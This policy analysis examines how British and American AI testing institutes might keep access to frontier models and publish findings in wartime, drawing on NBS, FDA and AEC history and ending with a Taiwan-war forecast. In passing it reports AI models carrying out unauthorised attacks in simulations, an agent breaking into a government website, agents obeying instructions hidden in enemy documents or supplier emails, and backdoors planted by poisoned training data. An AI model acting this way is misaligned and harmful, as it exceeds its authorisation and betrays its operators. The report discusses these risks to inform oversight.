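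A model at that price would probably be well behind the frontier. It might keep some public services running if American companies withdrew, but UK AISI could not use it to find out what the newest American models can do.

Britain has gained access to American technology before by developing a capability of its own. British scientists helped to develop the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Britain then built its own weapons and first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. A year later, the two countries signed an agreement to work together again. Regaining access took 12 years and a very large national programme, whereas a lead in AI lasts months.

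A cheaper option is to test open models, which requires nobody's permission. In July 2026 UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American companies cut off UK AISI completely, it could probably still learn what their models could do in cyberattacks, but several months late and only while other developers kept publishing strong open models. It would learn much less about the American companies' own safeguards.

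Britain has also worked with countries in a similar position. On 25 May 2026 UK AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to collaborate on good testing practice and share research findings, and on 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. Australia is a useful partner because it already exchanges secret intelligence with Britain, and because an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government websites. But like Britain, it has no developer of frontier models, so the two institutes can share methods and divide up work but cannot get each other a model that an American company has withheld.

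The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which CAISI's predecessor helped launch, has a similar limit. By February 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have since concentrated on how to run tests and interpret the results, most recently at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information.

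The network's narrower purpose probably makes it easier for a US administration that dislikes talk of safety to take part. It also makes the network less useful in a dispute, because agreeing on how to measure a danger does not oblige anyone to hand over a model.

UK AISI's best bargaining tool may be its own staff. CAISI has a much smaller budget, and the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together within weeks of the June export controls. An American official who ended British access would lose some of the British staff's help.

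### The French arrangement

France has tied its institute to the security state more openly than Britain has. In early 2025 it set up the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) from four existing bodies: the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, acting for the prime minister, steers it with a directorate of the economy ministry.

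The Secretariat also prepares the meetings at which the French president and senior ministers decide on defence. In a war, INESIA's results could therefore reach the country's leaders through an office that already serves them. UK AISI now has a similar link, because it has moved to the Cabinet Office, which also contains the National Security Secretariat. British security officials have advised on UK AISI's work, whereas the French defence secretariat formally directs INESIA's.

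This arrangement gives French testers a clear route to secret intelligence and makes it clear which office to hold responsible. But an office that protects state secrets will tend to keep a worrying result private, and the economy ministry is unlikely to push for its publication. The arrangement also does not by itself give France access to American models. France is a little less exposed than Britain because its officials can test models from Mistral, a French developer, without asking Washington, though Mistral's models have trailed the best American ones.

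### If Britain fought beside the United States

Neither government has published a plan for UK AISI's access to American models in a war. The best evidence of what would happen comes from the events of 2026 and from how the two countries have shared secrets in the past.

If British forces were fighting alongside American ones, the Pentagon would want the British to use compatible systems, so they would probably get good access to American models. GCHQ probably would too, because it has exchanged intelligence with its American counterpart under an agreement since 1946. UK AISI might get less access than either. In a war, the United States would have more reason to secure its own systems before sharing a model, which was the administration official's argument for testing at home first. Developers would also have less staff time and computing power to spare for outside testers. Ministers might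 then send the institute's researchers to help Dstl or GCHQ, where they could see the newest models but would be working for the war effort.

Britain would receive more classified information, but with gaps. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American rules against showing documents to foreigners kept some material from British officers who were helping to run the campaign.

The institute would have the least freedom to publish in this position. Suppose it found that hidden text in a captured document could mislead a model that allied headquarters used to summarise intelligence. If it published the finding, the enemy would learn the trick. If it told only the Pentagon and the developer, they could repair the fault or accept the risk, and the British public would not know which. Ministers would have a good reason to keep that finding secret for a while, but they could give the same reason for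 withholding findings that were merely embarrassing.

A test that used American secrets would face further restrictions, because by convention a country that receives intelligence does not release it without the consent of the country that supplied it. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published a summary of American information about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The Foreign Secretary had warned that Washington might share less intelligence if the court did so. Intelligence sharing continued, but in 2013 Parliament made it easier for courts to hear such evidence in secret.

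### If Britain helped without fighting

Britain could instead offer bases, intelligence and supplies without sending its forces into combat. It did something like this in the Vietnam War, when Harold Wilson refused to send troops but intelligence cooperation continued.

UK AISI's access would then probably look much as it did in autumn 2026, with some models arriving late and ministers negotiating over others. Britain would have a strong case for seeing models that were good at hacking, since an enemy might attack its networks in revenge for its help and the NCSC would need to know what such attacks could look like. But Washington could delay a model if it thought Britain was doing too little, much as it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia.

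Britain would share less operational intelligence with the Americans than a combatant would, so fewer of the institute's findings would contain American secrets. In principle, the institute would be freer to publish, but a minister might still hold back a report on an American model to avoid losing access to the next one. The peacetime record is mildly encouraging. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and Washington still reportedly restored access two weeks later. An administration at war would probably be less patient with a report that a model its forces relied on might act without permission.

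### If Britain stayed out

The effect of staying out would depend on whether Britain also opposed the war. A government that kept quiet might keep most of its access to commercial models, since American companies would still want British customers. It could expect to lose more if it criticised the war and refused to let American forces use its bases. New Zealand is the nearest precedent. After it turned away a US warship in 1985 under its policy against nuclear weapons, the United States cut back military and intelligence cooperation for years, but did not expel New Zealand from the intelligence alliance that the two countries share with Britain, Canada and Australia.

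UK AISI would probably lose early access to unreleased models first, because the White House could end it by phoning each developer. Export controls would come next. The Commerce Department had applied them to both friends and rivals in June 2026. UK AISI would then have to rely on open models. Australia's institute might want to help, but it could not share results containing American secrets if Australia were fighting beside the United States.

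The institute would be freer to publish than in either of the other positions, because tests of open models involve no American secrets and ministers would have less access to American models left to protect. But it would know less about the models American forces were using, the ones people would most want it to examine.

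## What civilian testing bodies did in earlier wars

No public record shows either AI institute playing a part in the war with Iran, so the best evidence of what civilian testers do in wartime comes from older bodies. One is NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. In the Second World War it went from checking measuring instruments to designing weapons, and it had no power to refuse the military anything. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did have such power and set conditions on the military's use of unapproved drugs. The Pentagon then broke many of those conditions.

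### The National Bureau of Standards

Before the Second World War, the US National Bureau of Standards mostly tested goods, researched measurement and wrote specifications. In the late 1930s its inspectors went from state to state checking the scales that weighed lorries, and found about three in four inaccurate. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, the Bureau's director, Lyman Briggs, sent the Commerce Department a list of services it could offer "in the event of war". Most extended its ordinary work, such as certifying instruments and making more optical glass. As late as February 1940 the Bureau had "very few projects" for the War Department, according to NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history.

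This changed because the Bureau began working for the National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt approved in June 1940. The committee could propose weapons research and pay laboratories to do it, and it gave the Bureau more than 20 projects. By the time the United States entered the war in December 1941, 90 per cent of the Bureau's staff were doing war research.

| | Staff | Total funds | Money from other agencies, compared with Congress's appropriation |
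|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | 950 | Just over $3 million | One-sixth |
| 1941 | 1,204 | Just over $3 million | Half |
| 1944 | 2,372 | $13.5 million | Almost twice |

The Bureau also became secretive. Briggs closed the laboratories to all but official visitors, and military police later patrolled the grounds. The Bureau limited its 1941 annual report to non-confidential work, then stopped printing the reports because so little of its work was still open, though the Commerce Department said this was to save paper, manpower and money.

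The Bureau also continued its ordinary testing, and was often strict. Arms factories checked their tools against gauge blocks, pieces of metal of precisely known size. Demand for the blocks rose so fast that inexperienced firms began making them, and the Bureau rejected large numbers of inaccurate sets. It also tested 75,000 pounds of quartz a month for military radios and found only about a quarter of it suitable. These rejections must have delayed some deliveries, but the armed forces had good reason to want strict testing, since a factory with a faulty gauge could make thousands of shells that didn't fit their guns.

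### The proximity fuze and the uranium programme

The Bureau's best-known weapon was the proximity fuze, which sets off a bomb or shell near its target instead of on impact. The fuze is a radio transmitter and receiver about the size of a light bulb. It sends out radio waves continuously, and as it nears the ground or an aircraft, the reflected waves grow stronger until they trip an electronic switch. Shells and bombs with these fuzes were 5 to 20 times as effective as those with ordinary fuzes.

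The work came to the Bureau because three of its engineers, Harry Diamond, Wilbur Hinman and Allen Astin, had built small radio instruments for weather balloons. They adapted this civilian skill to make fuzes for bombs, rockets and mortars. Schooley's *NBS Moves West* also describes the Bureau's guided missile, the Bat, which steered towards the reflection of its own radio signal.

The Bureau's part in the atomic bomb was very different. Briggs chaired the government's advisory committee on uranium, which in July 1941 recommended grants totaling $335,000. The bomb eventually cost more than $2 billion. Briggs was more interested in nuclear power than in a weapon and wanted to delay building pilot plants until scientists knew which method worked best. Other scientists feared that Germany was ahead. A week before Pearl Harbor, his committee recommended an all-out effort, but in June 1942 a smaller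 group under the chemist James Conant replaced the committee. By May 1943 the Army had taken over the research contracts.

Briggs's caution was the closest the Bureau came to holding back a weapon. He was cautious because he doubted that the science was ready, not because he had found the bomb to be unsafe or wrong. Officials who wanted to move faster moved the decisions elsewhere.

After that the Bureau mainly tested materials for the project. Boron absorbs neutrons, so even traces of it in graphite or uranium can prevent a chain reaction. Clement Rodden's group at the Bureau worked out how to measure these traces, which allowed manufacturers to make purer graphite. By the end of 1945 the Bureau had done almost 30,000 analyses for the project, with little more than 60 people working on it full time.

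Some of them did not know what the work was for. Carl Kiess, who studied the energy states of uranium, thought uranium might power aeroplanes or submarines. He later said that a bomb was "the last thing in the world" he had imagined. Such secrecy removes one possible check on a weapon, because testers cannot object to a use they do not know about.

### Giving up the weapons work

The Bureau continued its fuze and missile programmes after the war ended, and the Korean War of 1950–53 made them much larger. In the 1952 financial year the military supplied 80 per cent of the Bureau's budget, and the war "almost caused it to lose its identity" as the national measurement laboratory, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. Between 1949 and 1952 the staff for its basic programmes fell from 1,728 to 1,400, as many junior scientists moved to military projects.

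In 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks dismissed Astin, by then the Bureau's director, in a dispute over the Bureau's finding that AD-X2, a powder that supposedly revived car batteries, did not work. Weeks reinstated him after scientists protested. He also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the Bureau. According to NIST's *The Crucial Decade*, the Academy's committee concluded that basic research at the Bureau was losing ground to weapons work "at a tragic rate", and that weapons development belonged in the Pentagon except in wartime.

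On 27 September 1953 the National Bureau of Standards lost four divisions. According to the official history, almost 1,600 people went to the Army and more than 400 to the Navy, but Physics Today's *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (1953) put the total at about 1,600. The Bureau lost over a third of its staff and more than half of its $50 million budget.

Congress was slow to make up the difference. Other agencies still paid the Bureau more than three times as much as Congress did, and Prince Preston, a Georgia congressman, complained that this left Congress with too little control. If his committee cut the Bureau's budget, the Bureau could take on more work for other departments. The Bureau had recovered by the late 1950s, but it had developed weapons for eight years after the Second World War, until a political crisis ended that role.

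### The National Physical Laboratory

Britain's counterpart, the National Physical Laboratory, opened at the beginning of the twentieth century to apply science to industry. At its busiest it tested 10,000 taxi meters a year. It also had wind tunnels and long water tanks for testing model ships. It had no more power over the armed forces than the American Bureau did.

In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), sent a government committee a report on detecting aircraft by radio. In a trial soon afterwards, he detected a bomber using signals from a BBC transmitter. This led to the chain of radar stations that guarded the English coast when war came in 1939. In 1942 early tests of the bouncing bomb took place in the laboratory's ship tanks, and the Royal Air Force attacked German dams with the bomb the following May (*NPL's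 History Highlights*).

The laboratory was therefore an enabler too. But in 1936 the Air Ministry moved radar development to its own research station at Bawdsey in Suffolk and put Watson-Watt in charge. Unlike the American Bureau with its fuze, the laboratory did not have to run a large weapons programme, so it had less to give up after the war. In 1946 it was already building one of the first computers, to a design by Alan Turing.

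### The FDA before the Gulf War

The FDA decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Until it approves a drug, doctors may use it only under FDA supervision and normally need each patient's informed consent, meaning the patient knows the drug is unapproved and can refuse it. In 1990 the FDA's rules allowed one exception to the consent requirement, for dying patients who could not give consent.

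That autumn, American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia to face Iraq, which had chemical weapons and possibly biological ones. The Pentagon wanted to protect them with two products that the FDA had not approved for that use. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet to be taken before an attack with the nerve gas soman. Doctors had long prescribed it in larger doses for a muscle disease. The other was a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism.

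According to a RAND study, as summarised on GulfLINK, the Pentagon's website on Gulf War illnesses, the Pentagon and the FDA held talks and ruled out any action by the Pentagon without the FDA. The FDA, a civilian regulator, thus kept its authority over soldiers' medicine on the eve of the war. The Pentagon then asked the FDA to change the rule.

In a letter of 30 October, the Pentagon argued that a commander could not excuse soldiers from a mission because they refused a drug, and that it would be indefensible to send them into nerve gas without protection. It added that one soldier's refusal could endanger the rest of the unit. The Pentagon proposed that the head of the FDA decide on each drug separately, so that someone "outside of military channels" would review the evidence.

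The FDA agreed. The FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) took effect on 21 December, less than eight weeks after the Pentagon's letter, and the public could comment only afterwards. To obtain a waiver, the Pentagon had to meet several conditions:

- It had to explain in writing why consent was not feasible for that drug in that operation.
- An ethics board had to approve the use of the drug without consent.
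- No satisfactory alternative could be available, and withholding the drug had to be against the soldiers' own interests.
- The Pentagon had to collect data on the use of the drug and send them to the FDA.
- The waiver expired after a year, or sooner if the operation ended.

The FDA granted waivers for both products in early January 1991, days before the bombing of Iraq began on 17 January. A soldier and his wife challenged the rule in court. A district judge upheld it that month, and an appeals court did so in July, after the war had ended.

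### How the Pentagon kept its promises

The FDA had based its waivers largely on the Pentagon's promise to give troops information about the products. The FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics* (1999) reports that the Pentagon did not distribute the information sheet on pyridostigmine as it had promised, and that some soldiers took the wrong amount or ignored orders to take it. The packets lacked the agreed label. Reports of side effects did not reach the FDA promptly, and medical staff did not record doses of the botulism vaccine in soldiers' permanent immunisation records.

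Commanders in the Gulf also decided to make the vaccine voluntary, which undermined the Pentagon's claim that it could not let soldiers choose. The rule then required the Pentagon to obtain written consent, but the FDA concluded that it had not routinely done so. The Pentagon told the FDA about the decision in March 1991, after the fighting had ended.

The FDA also learned after the war that a military ethics board had recommended giving the vaccine only with consent. A different military board had then approved its use without consent, and it is unclear whether its members knew of the earlier advice.

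Many veterans fell ill and some blamed the two products, but the missing records made it harder to tell whether they were right. RAND's summary from the late 1990s found that the data did not support the claim. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that pyridostigmine was one cause of the illness, and scientists still disagree.

The FDA did not formally list the breaches until 1997, more than six years after the war. By then its officials disagreed about whether to keep the rule. It asked for public comments, and 119 of the 134 it received called for repeal. The FDA was ready to revoke the rule, but the Pentagon objected.

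Congress settled the dispute in October 1998 by allowing only the President to waive consent. The next year the FDA set stricter conditions for a waiver. The ethics board must now include at least three people from outside the government, and the Pentagon must show that it can track each drug from the supplier to the soldier who takes it. But the law also lets the President waive consent in the interests of national security, and it sets no criteria for doing so.

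### The law on emergency authorisation

In 2003 Congress created the emergency use authorisation, a faster route for military emergencies, and the Project BioShield Act of 2004 extended it to civilian ones. After the government declares an emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work, its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. This standard is lower than the one for ordinary approval. People must normally be free to refuse the product, though the President can remove that choice for members of the armed forces.

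In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for that use. The Pentagon then asked for an emergency authorisation, the first under the new law. The FDA granted it in January 2005 on condition that troops could refuse without punishment. In 2021 the Pentagon likewise kept Covid-19 vaccination voluntary until the FDA had fully approved a vaccine, and made it compulsory the next day.

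In 2017 some members of Congress wanted to let the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products itself. The FDA objected, and under a compromise it kept the decision but had to give military requests priority. A regulator that answers quickly gives the armed forces less reason to bypass it. The FDA had earlier made it easier to approve drugs against poisons and germs by accepting evidence from animals when human trials would be unethical. In 2003 pyridostigmine became the first drug approved this way, for use against the nerve agent soman.

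### The Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, made the United States' nuclear bombs and had physical custody of them. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody, and President Truman refused. In April 1951, when he feared that the Korean War might spread, he transferred nine bombs to the Air Force. During the 1950s the military took over most of the stockpile. The Commission never had the final say over using the bombs, and it kept custody only as long as presidents wanted it to.

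The Atomic Energy Commission's civilian work involved a conflict of interest. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage private nuclear power and also to license the plants and protect the public from them. Two years later its safety advisers reported that they had too little evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission let the builders go ahead and did not publish the advice. Congress then required the advisers to report publicly on such plans. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

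In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave the weapons and the promotion of nuclear energy to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. This resolved the conflict of interest over civilian power stations, but the new regulator had no authority over nuclear weapons and very little over the plants that made them. Congress did not set up a safety board for those plants until 1988, and that board can only make recommendations.

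CAISI has a milder version of the old Commission's problem, because Lutnick told it both to test American models and to defend their makers against foreign regulation. Separating the two tasks would make its tests more credible but would not give it a say in how the military uses the models.

### Testing weapons during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan

DOT&E had leverage because a major weapon cannot enter full-scale production until DOT&E has reported on it. But in Iraq and Afghanistan the armed forces often sent new equipment to the troops before it reached that stage, so the report would have come too late. Congress therefore required early fielding reports on such equipment from DOT&E in the defence authorisation act for 2007. DOT&E sent three to the defence secretary and Congress in the 2007 financial year and published more than 20 from 2009 onwards.

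The best-known case is the MRAP, a heavily armoured vehicle that protects its crew from roadside bombs. The Pentagon ordered 15,838 of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*. It agreed to buy at least four vehicles from each of nine suppliers and based later orders on the results of progressively harder tests (DefenceTalk's *Defense Acquisitions*). Production, testing and delivery happened at the same time.

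The testers found serious weaknesses, and the manufacturers changed their designs almost immediately. General Michael Brogan, who ran the Marine Corps' buying command, told Congress in 2009 that the programme had completed every normal step, though not always in the usual order. DOT&E reported that military testers had saved weeks or months on several projects by combining tests with training for the first unit to receive the equipment. DOT&E later used lessons from the MRAP to plan tests of a lighter version for Afghanistan.

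DOT&E acted as both an enabler and a brake. It helped the Pentagon deliver the vehicles sooner, and its findings stopped the Pentagon from continuing to buy designs with known faults. Doing both was easier than it would be with many other systems, because the MRAP relied on proven technology and had one main purpose, and testers could set off a mine under a vehicle and find out within seconds whether the crew would have survived.

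Other equipment did less well. In an annual report to the Department of Defense, an earlier head of the office wrote that some systems had reached the troops even though they were "not effective and/or not suitable". In 2009 DOT&E wrote full reports on eight systems and judged two of them unsuitable for combat. Commanders can learn about such a system's problems from an early report, but they may have nothing better to use.

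### Why some restraint survived

| Body | Could it refuse the military? | What it did in wartime | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Standards | No | Designed fuzes and missiles, tested materials | Lost its weapons divisions in 1953 |
| National Physical Laboratory | No | Tested the bouncing bomb, having begun radar before the war | Went back to civilian research |
| FDA | Yes, over unapproved drugs | Waived consent for two products, with conditions | Exposed the breaches and tightened the conditions |
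| Atomic Energy Commission | Only while the President wished it to keep the bombs | Handed nine bombs to the Air Force | Congress split it in 1974 |
| DOT&E | No, but it could delay full-scale production | Tested vehicles while factories were building them | Kept its legal duty to report, though Hegseth has since cut its staff |

The Pentagon spent months negotiating with the FDA because the law required the FDA's agreement, whereas nobody needed Briggs's permission to build an atomic bomb. The FDA could have refused but agreed, and the Pentagon then broke some of the conditions. Because these were in writing, the FDA could later show which ones had been broken, and Congress and the FDA could tighten the rules before the next war. The Bureau's war work had no such conditions and no end date, which is partly why its weapons programmes continued for eight years after the war.

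Whether the military complied with a check also depended on the check's purpose. The Army accepted the Bureau's rejection of bad gauges, and the Pentagon acted on tests that showed how a bomb could kill the crew of an MRAP, because both improved military equipment. The Pentagon neglected the FDA's conditions on information and record-keeping, which protected individual soldiers but did little to help win the war. Someone outside the armed forces has to enforce such conditions during the war. The FDA depended on the Pentagon's own reports, so it discovered most of the breaches too late.

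A body's source of funding also affected its independence. The Bureau relied increasingly on payments from the armed forces and designed weapons for them, while the FDA had its own budget and judged drugs that others had developed. DOT&E complicates this explanation because it belongs to the Pentagon and still published unwelcome findings. Its director had a legal duty to report to Congress, which gave him some protection from his own department.

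Five bodies are too few to prove any of this. The Gulf War also involved only about six weeks of fighting, and the FDA had to decide on just two products. In a longer war, with dozens of requests and soldiers dying of something an unapproved drug might prevent, the FDA might have conceded far more.

### How far the comparison fits the AI institutes

UK AISI and CAISI have no statutory veto, so legally they resemble the Bureau more than the FDA. This suggests they would take on military work as soon as the armed forces asked, and would find it hard to stop afterwards.

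But the institutes are much smaller than the Bureau was. The Bureau's 1940 budget of just over $3 million would be worth roughly $70 million today, seven times what CAISI receives. It had 950 staff before its wartime growth, compared with about 100 at UK AISI. The Bureau could set up a weapons division and continue its other work. A closer precedent for the institutes is one of its fuze teams, most of whose members went to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943. The loss hardly affected the Bureau, but either institute might be unable to test new models if 30 of its best researchers left for a military laboratory.

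The institutes also test products that belong to private companies. The Army needed the Bureau for its fuze because the Bureau's engineers had designed it, but the Pentagon can buy a model directly from OpenAI or Google. The institutes are therefore unlikely to become weapons suppliers as the Bureau did. They can instead offer the armed forces evidence about which models work, and researchers who know how to get the best results from them.

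Testing private products also exposes a small agency to pressure. Weeks dismissed Astin over tests of a battery powder, and CAISI, which belongs to the same department, tests the products of some of the richest companies in the world. Unlike a drug company, which needs FDA approval to sell a medicine, an AI developer can stop sending its models to CAISI.

In the 1940s, no law gave the Bureau power over the armed forces, but gauge makers had to meet its standards because arms factories relied on its certificates. The Pentagon could give CAISI similar influence, even without a veto, by refusing to buy any model that CAISI had not tested. It would be most likely to require tests for faults that endanger its own operations, such as a model obeying instructions hidden in an enemy document, and least likely to require them for risks that fall mainly on other people.

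## What the institutes would probably do in a war over Taiwan

A war with China over Taiwan would test the AI institutes much harder than the war with Iran did. China has skilled state hackers and its own developers of advanced models, and fighting around Taiwan would cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

Hardly anyone has written directly about what the institutes would do in a war over Taiwan. The closest is Khlaaf's short February 2025 statement on UK AISI's partnership with Dstl, but she was writing about defence use in general. Any forecast therefore has to draw on how officials, companies and armed forces behaved in 2026 and in earlier wars.

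Some steps in a forecast like this have much better support than others. A step is "documented" if the people involved have already done something similar, an "inference" if it follows from existing rules, incentives or precedents, and a "guess" if it has little support.

### Assumptions about the war

American intelligence agencies do not expect this war in 2027. In March 2026 they judged that Chinese leaders had no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*. They also thought an amphibious assault would run a high risk of failing, especially if American forces intervened, as Yang (2026) reported in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*. By October, officials considered an invasion unlikely before 2028, citing delays in China's military preparations and Beijing's interest in the outcome of Taiwan's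 2028 election, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026).

American commanders still plan around 2027. The date comes from Admiral Philip Davidson's warning to Congress in March 2021 that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his command was still working towards that date as a deadline for readiness rather than a forecast (reported in ChinaTechNews.com, *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?*, 2026).

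The case below rests on five assumptions:

- China spends about six weeks holding exercises around Taiwan and stopping ships, then attacks in mid-2027. The United States fights, and nobody uses nuclear weapons.
- Britain provides bases, intelligence and help with cyber defence, but few combat forces.
- CAISI is still small and reports informally to the White House, and UK AISI is still in the Cabinet Office. Neither can block a model.
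- American developers still make the best models, with Chinese developers some months behind.
- Chinese hackers attack civilian networks in both countries.

The third assumption matters most, because a law that required the Pentagon to wait for CAISI's tests would change much of the argument. The length of the war matters too. Beijing would want to win quickly, and if it did so within weeks, the institutes would have little time to affect anything.

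### The weeks of crisis

The White House would probably start by directing CAISI more closely, because it can easily do so informally. CAISI's staff already report informally to a White House office (documented). In a crisis, the staff would get more requests from the National Cyber Director or the Super Intelligence Force, and the Commerce Secretary might hear about some of them only afterwards (inference). UK AISI would not have to move, since the Cabinet Office already coordinates the British government's response to emergencies. Its director would probably brief Burnham's cabinet committee on AI (inference).

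Both governments would want to know how much damage Chinese attackers could do with AI. The institutes can partly answer this by testing the Chinese models they have already downloaded (documented). They would also help find weaknesses in their own countries' systems. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced an urgent programme to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. Earlier exercises had found over 400 software flaws, and a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. UK AISI was already due to work with the NCSC on containing rogue AI agents, so ministers could easily give it more of this work (inference).

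Officials would also worry about enemies using American models. In September Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target US naval forces (CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*). With American and Chinese fleets facing each other near Taiwan, the government would want to know whether a Chinese officer with a false account could get the same help. CAISI and UK AISI know how to test a model's safeguards, and a bad result might lead a developer to restrict the public version (inference), though American forces could keep using theirs.

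Lutnick's June letter shows that the government can quickly restrict foreign access to a model (documented), and in a crisis with China it would probably do so again for the models best at hacking (inference). Developers would mostly cooperate with American testers, since none would want to be the one that refused (inference). They would also have contracts to protect. In his June memorandum on national security AI, Trump told agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to his administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). British testers might have to wait for the Americans to finish, as they reportedly did in September (inference).

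CAISI had already stopped publishing on American models by then (documented). Its reports on Chinese models would be more likely to continue, because they could help persuade allies not to buy Chinese AI (inference). Officials would have a plausible reason for keeping the rest secret, because Chinese researchers study American AI policy closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which analyzes Trump's memorandum and his earlier order on frontier models, appeared less than three weeks after he signed the memorandum. UK AISI would probably keep publishing advice for businesses but withhold findings about models that allied forces used (inference).

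Few staff would move to the NSA or GCHQ at this stage. Getting a security clearance takes months, so only people who already had one could go at short notice. Perhaps a handful would, though this is a guess.

### The first month of fighting

The Iran war shows how quickly AI can become part of a military campaign. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the next strike could be turned round in under four hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Even if AI led commanders to the wrong target in only one of every hundred strikes, that would mean three or four wrong strikes a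 day.

Nobody would wait for a civilian institute at that speed. Commanders would use the models already on their networks, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had approved eight suppliers for its most secret networks. The Pentagon would also choose replacements itself (documented). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Such feedback is useful, but it doesn't show how often a model picks the wrong target.

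The institutes' reporting lines would probably stay the same, because few ministers would reorganise a small office during a war (guess). The institutes would lend more of their staff to military and intelligence bodies, perhaps a fifth of the technical team (guess). The staff most likely to go would have clearances and experience of cyber tests, and losing them would weaken the institutes most.

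American testers would keep their access to models and do more of their work in classified rooms, which CAISI's agreements already allow (documented). They might get less help from developers, whose best engineers would be dealing with military customers, and a question from CAISI about an odd test result could wait for days (guess). Britain might get new models late, or only through GCHQ (inference).

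The institutes would deal with urgent faults first. Suppose an AI agent that orders fuel and spare parts for an American base sends a shipment to the wrong port. Somebody has to find out whether it made a mistake or obeyed an instruction that an enemy hid in a supplier's email. CAISI has tested agents for vulnerability to hidden instructions, so the Pentagon might ask it for help (guess). The investigation would be difficult because testers would have to check every step the agent took. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final answer and could miss a huge mistake along the way.

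The institutes would publish almost nothing about models in use by the armed forces (inference).

Mistakes that hurt foreign civilians would be less likely to reach the institutes. An American strike hit a school in Iran in 2026, allegedly because of out-of-date data. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an AI algorithm had reportedly identified the target and human reviewers missed the error. A United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a potential war crime. Neither institute is known to have investigated the strike, and neither would have the authority to demand records after a similar one in a war with China.

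### A war lasting a year or more

Computing power would become scarce in a long war. Taiwan makes more chips than anywhere else, and about a fifth of world trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to Fakti.bg's *US intelligence*. Existing data centres would keep running, but developers could not easily replace broken chips or expand. Testers would probably have to compete with the armed forces and developers for computing power. UK AISI might manage better than CAISI because it has priority on publicly funded supercomputers, unless ministers gave those to Dstl.

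Governments would also have time to reorganise. Washington could formally move CAISI to the NSA or put it under the Director of National Intelligence (guess). The institutes would probably get larger budgets, with much of the new money coming from defence, and hire more people with security clearances (inference). The old Bureau of Standards grew this way in the 1940s, and its basic research later suffered. If a developer stopped cooperating, a president might try to use the Defense Production Act to get access to its models (guess). This would seldom be necessary, because developers would want to keep their military contracts.

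Congress and Parliament would grow less tolerant of secrecy as the war went on, especially after a scandal. The institutes might then publish short unclassified summaries of their tests, months after running them (this is a guess).

The institutes' work would probably shift towards slower dangers. One is theft. A rival that copied the weights of the best American model would gain at once what had taken its maker months to build. Another is sabotage. An enemy could plant false material in training data, or bribe an engineer to add a backdoor to an update. Both sides would have more reason to try theft and sabotage as the war went on (inference).

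Developers might also take more risks. In November 2026 UK AISI warned that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer. In a long war, a government that feared falling behind might urge a company to let its models do more of their own research, with fewer outsiders watching (guess). UK AISI is one of the few government bodies that have tested for this danger.

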